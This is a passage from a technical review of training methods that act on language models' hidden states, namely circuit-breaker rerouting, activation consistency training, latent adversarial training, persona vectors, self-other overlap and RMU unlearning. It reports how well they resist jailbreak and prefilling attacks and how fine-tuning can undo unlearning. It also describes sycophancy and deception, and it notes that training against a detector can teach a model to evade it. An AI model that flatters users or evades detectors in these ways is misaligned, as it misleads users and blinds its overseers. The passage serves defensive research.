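The rerouting loss is zero when a state is at right angles to the original one or points further away from it. The rerouting loss has almost all the weight early in training, and the two losses count equally by the end. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's long random target, but its length needed extensive tuning. The cosine has no target length to tune, so an engineer can move the rerouting loss to another depth without rescaling it.

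The user chooses which hidden states the algorithm collects, including which layers they come from. The algorithm trains low-rank changes to the weights. Zou and colleagues chose their settings by testing on a validation set of attacks.

Averaged over ten conditions, including one without an attack, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. In the prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, the share fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. This attack is a useful test of the researchers' argument, because a defence that only taught the model to open with a refusal would do little when the attacker writes the opening.

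With rerouting, the average for Mistral-7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. A version of Mistral trained against one known type of attack still answered 31.7%. It scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, compared with 7.53 for the rerouted model and 7.60 for the original.

### Matching the states of a cleaner prompt

The target can also come from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the observation that a model often answers well until someone adds a misleading cue to the prompt. They pair a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, with a wrapped one, which adds that the user prefers a wrong answer. Activation consistency training pulls the hidden states of the wrapped prompt towards those of the clean one:

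L = average over k and t of ‖h_(k,t)(wrapped) − sg(h^orig_(k,t)(clean))‖²

The stop-gradient sg keeps the target fixed. The average covers all layers, but only the positions t in the identical text at the end of the prompts, because training on every position made the models' behaviour diverge. The method doesn't train on any answers.

Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying hidden states from the clean prompt into the run on the wrapped one. Without this change, Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, resisted the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Copying the states at every layer raised this to 86%, and copying them at layer 20 alone raised it to 65%. With layer 20 alone, as with late steering, information about the user's suggestion could still reach the answer's tokens from the unchanged states in lower layers. The test does not show how well copying at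 another single layer would have worked.

They then compared training all layers with training only the second half, updating only the attention weights in every run. When the first half is frozen, the losses on its hidden states can't change, so only the late losses affect training.

| Gemma 2 2B | Resisted the suggestion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| All layers trained | 64.0% | 58.6% |
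| Second half trained | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Irpan and colleagues judge training only the second half of the layers to be worse, because the harmonic mean of the two scores was 0.600 instead of 0.612. But the confidence intervals of those means overlap slightly, and training only the second half achieved almost three quarters of the improvement with less than half the drop in MMLU score. Someone who cared more about general ability could reasonably prefer it.

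Even the version applied to all layers probably gives late layers more weight. It sums squared distances without adjusting for the norms of the hidden states, which are larger near the top, so those layers can dominate the loss.

Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues developed, puts the loss on the output instead. The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but the output loss was much better against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 52.2% with the hidden-state loss and to 2.9% with the output loss. However, the output loss also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 73.1% of them, compared with 98.1% before training and 95.2% with the hidden-state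 loss.

The two losses evidently train different things. In Gemma 3 4B, training with the output loss reduced sycophancy but moved the hidden states of the two prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to ignore a cue without representing the two prompts alike. Using both losses on Gemini gave about the same results as the output loss alone, perhaps because the hidden-state loss had too small a weight to matter.

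Consistency is useful only if the behaviour on the clean prompt is good. Irpan and colleagues kept only the training examples where the model had originally behaved safely. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. Training a model against a detector can also teach it to evade the detector.

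### Related methods without a fixed target

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, disturbs hidden states during training instead of pulling them towards a target. An inner search looks for the small disturbance δ that makes the model behave worst, and training then makes the model withstand it:

minimise over the weights: max over δ of L_output(h_k + δ)

The loss is computed on the output, so all layers receive a gradient, but only the layers above k have to handle the disturbance. Irpan and colleagues present consistency training as a simpler alternative, because it needs no search for the worst disturbance.

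Persona vectors are directions in the hidden state that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues (2025) added the vector for an unwanted trait to a model's hidden state during fine-tuning so that the model would not learn the trait from the data. Suppose the model could fit the data by moving its hidden state 3 units along the sycophancy vector. If the engineer supplies those 3 units during training, the model can fit the data without learning the shift. Removing the vector after training leaves a model that has learned less of the trait. This works only to the extent that the vector has the same effect as the change the model would otherwise have learned.

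Self-other overlap has almost the same form as activation consistency but uses different pairs of prompts. It aims to reduce deception by pulling together a model's hidden states for a prompt about itself and a matching prompt about someone else. The loss would be lowest if the model stopped distinguishing itself from others altogether, but the model needs that distinction to keep track of who said or wants what. A test of the method should therefore check whether the model can still do so.

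### Layers, effects and costs

The table compares the methods with measured results. Depth is the attachment layer divided by the number of layers.

| Method and model | Depth of the loss | How the researchers chose it | Target behaviour | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 0.22 | Sweep | WMDP accuracy near chance | MT-Bench down 0.23 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 0.25 | Sweep | WMDP accuracy near chance | MT-Bench down 0.06 |
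| Rerouting, Mistral-7B | Left to the user | Settings tuned on validation attacks | Harmful requests answered: 76.7% to 9.8% | MT-Bench 7.60 to 7.53 |
| Rerouting, Llama-3-8B | Left to the user | Settings tuned on validation attacks | Harmful requests answered: 38.1% to 3.8% | MT-Bench 8.05 to 8.00 |
| Activation consistency, Gemma 2 2B | All layers | Copying test, then a comparison with the second half | Suggestion resisted: 48.9% to 64.0% | MMLU 61.0% to 58.6% |
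| Activation consistency, Gemma 3 27B | All layers | Assumed from the smaller model | Suggestion resisted: 67.8% to 80.1% | MMLU 81.4% to 83.3% |
| Activation consistency, Gemini 2.5 Flash | All layers | Assumed from the smaller model | Suggestion resisted: 86.0% to 86.7% | MMLU 90.3% to 87.8% |

We can't rank the depths from these rows, because each method has a different goal. To make a model fail on a topic, a loss only has to give the later layers unusable input, and an early loss leaves many layers to spread that damage. Consistency training must keep the model able to answer, so the later layers must still be able to use the altered state. Only RMU's layer was chosen by a sweep over single layers, and that sweep used a target of fixed length, which put later layers at a disadvantage.

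### Whether fine-tuning reverses the change

RMU looked thorough in tests that didn't change the weights. Linear probes trained on the hidden states at each layer answered WMDP questions only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts, tested on one biology and one cybersecurity request, jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

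The researchers applied the first version of the method to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based. Fine-tuning the model on the same cybersecurity texts they had used for unlearning restored its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. They suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it alters only three layers.

The probes' failure is compatible with this explanation. A probe reads hidden states, and RMU scrambles those states when the text is hazardous. The weights above layer 7 may still hold much of the original model's knowledge but can't produce it from scrambled input. Fine-tuning may only need to make that input usable again. Some of the recovery could also be new learning, since the training texts contained the missing knowledge. A fairer test would be to train the model on some of the removed facts and question it on the others, as Guo and colleagues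 did with athletes' sports.

The durability of a change can depend on where it is made, since Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers survived retraining best. But they compared components by function rather than by depth. Moving RMU's loss from layer 7 to layer 28 while still training only three layers would leave 29 layers unchanged, as before, and the facts could remain intact below the loss instead of above it. A late loss has more layers below it to train, and training more of them might make the change harder to reverse.

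Reversal matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that offers its model only through an online service can apply unlearning as the last step, after any fine-tuning by customers. *The WMDP Benchmark* proposes RMU for that case.
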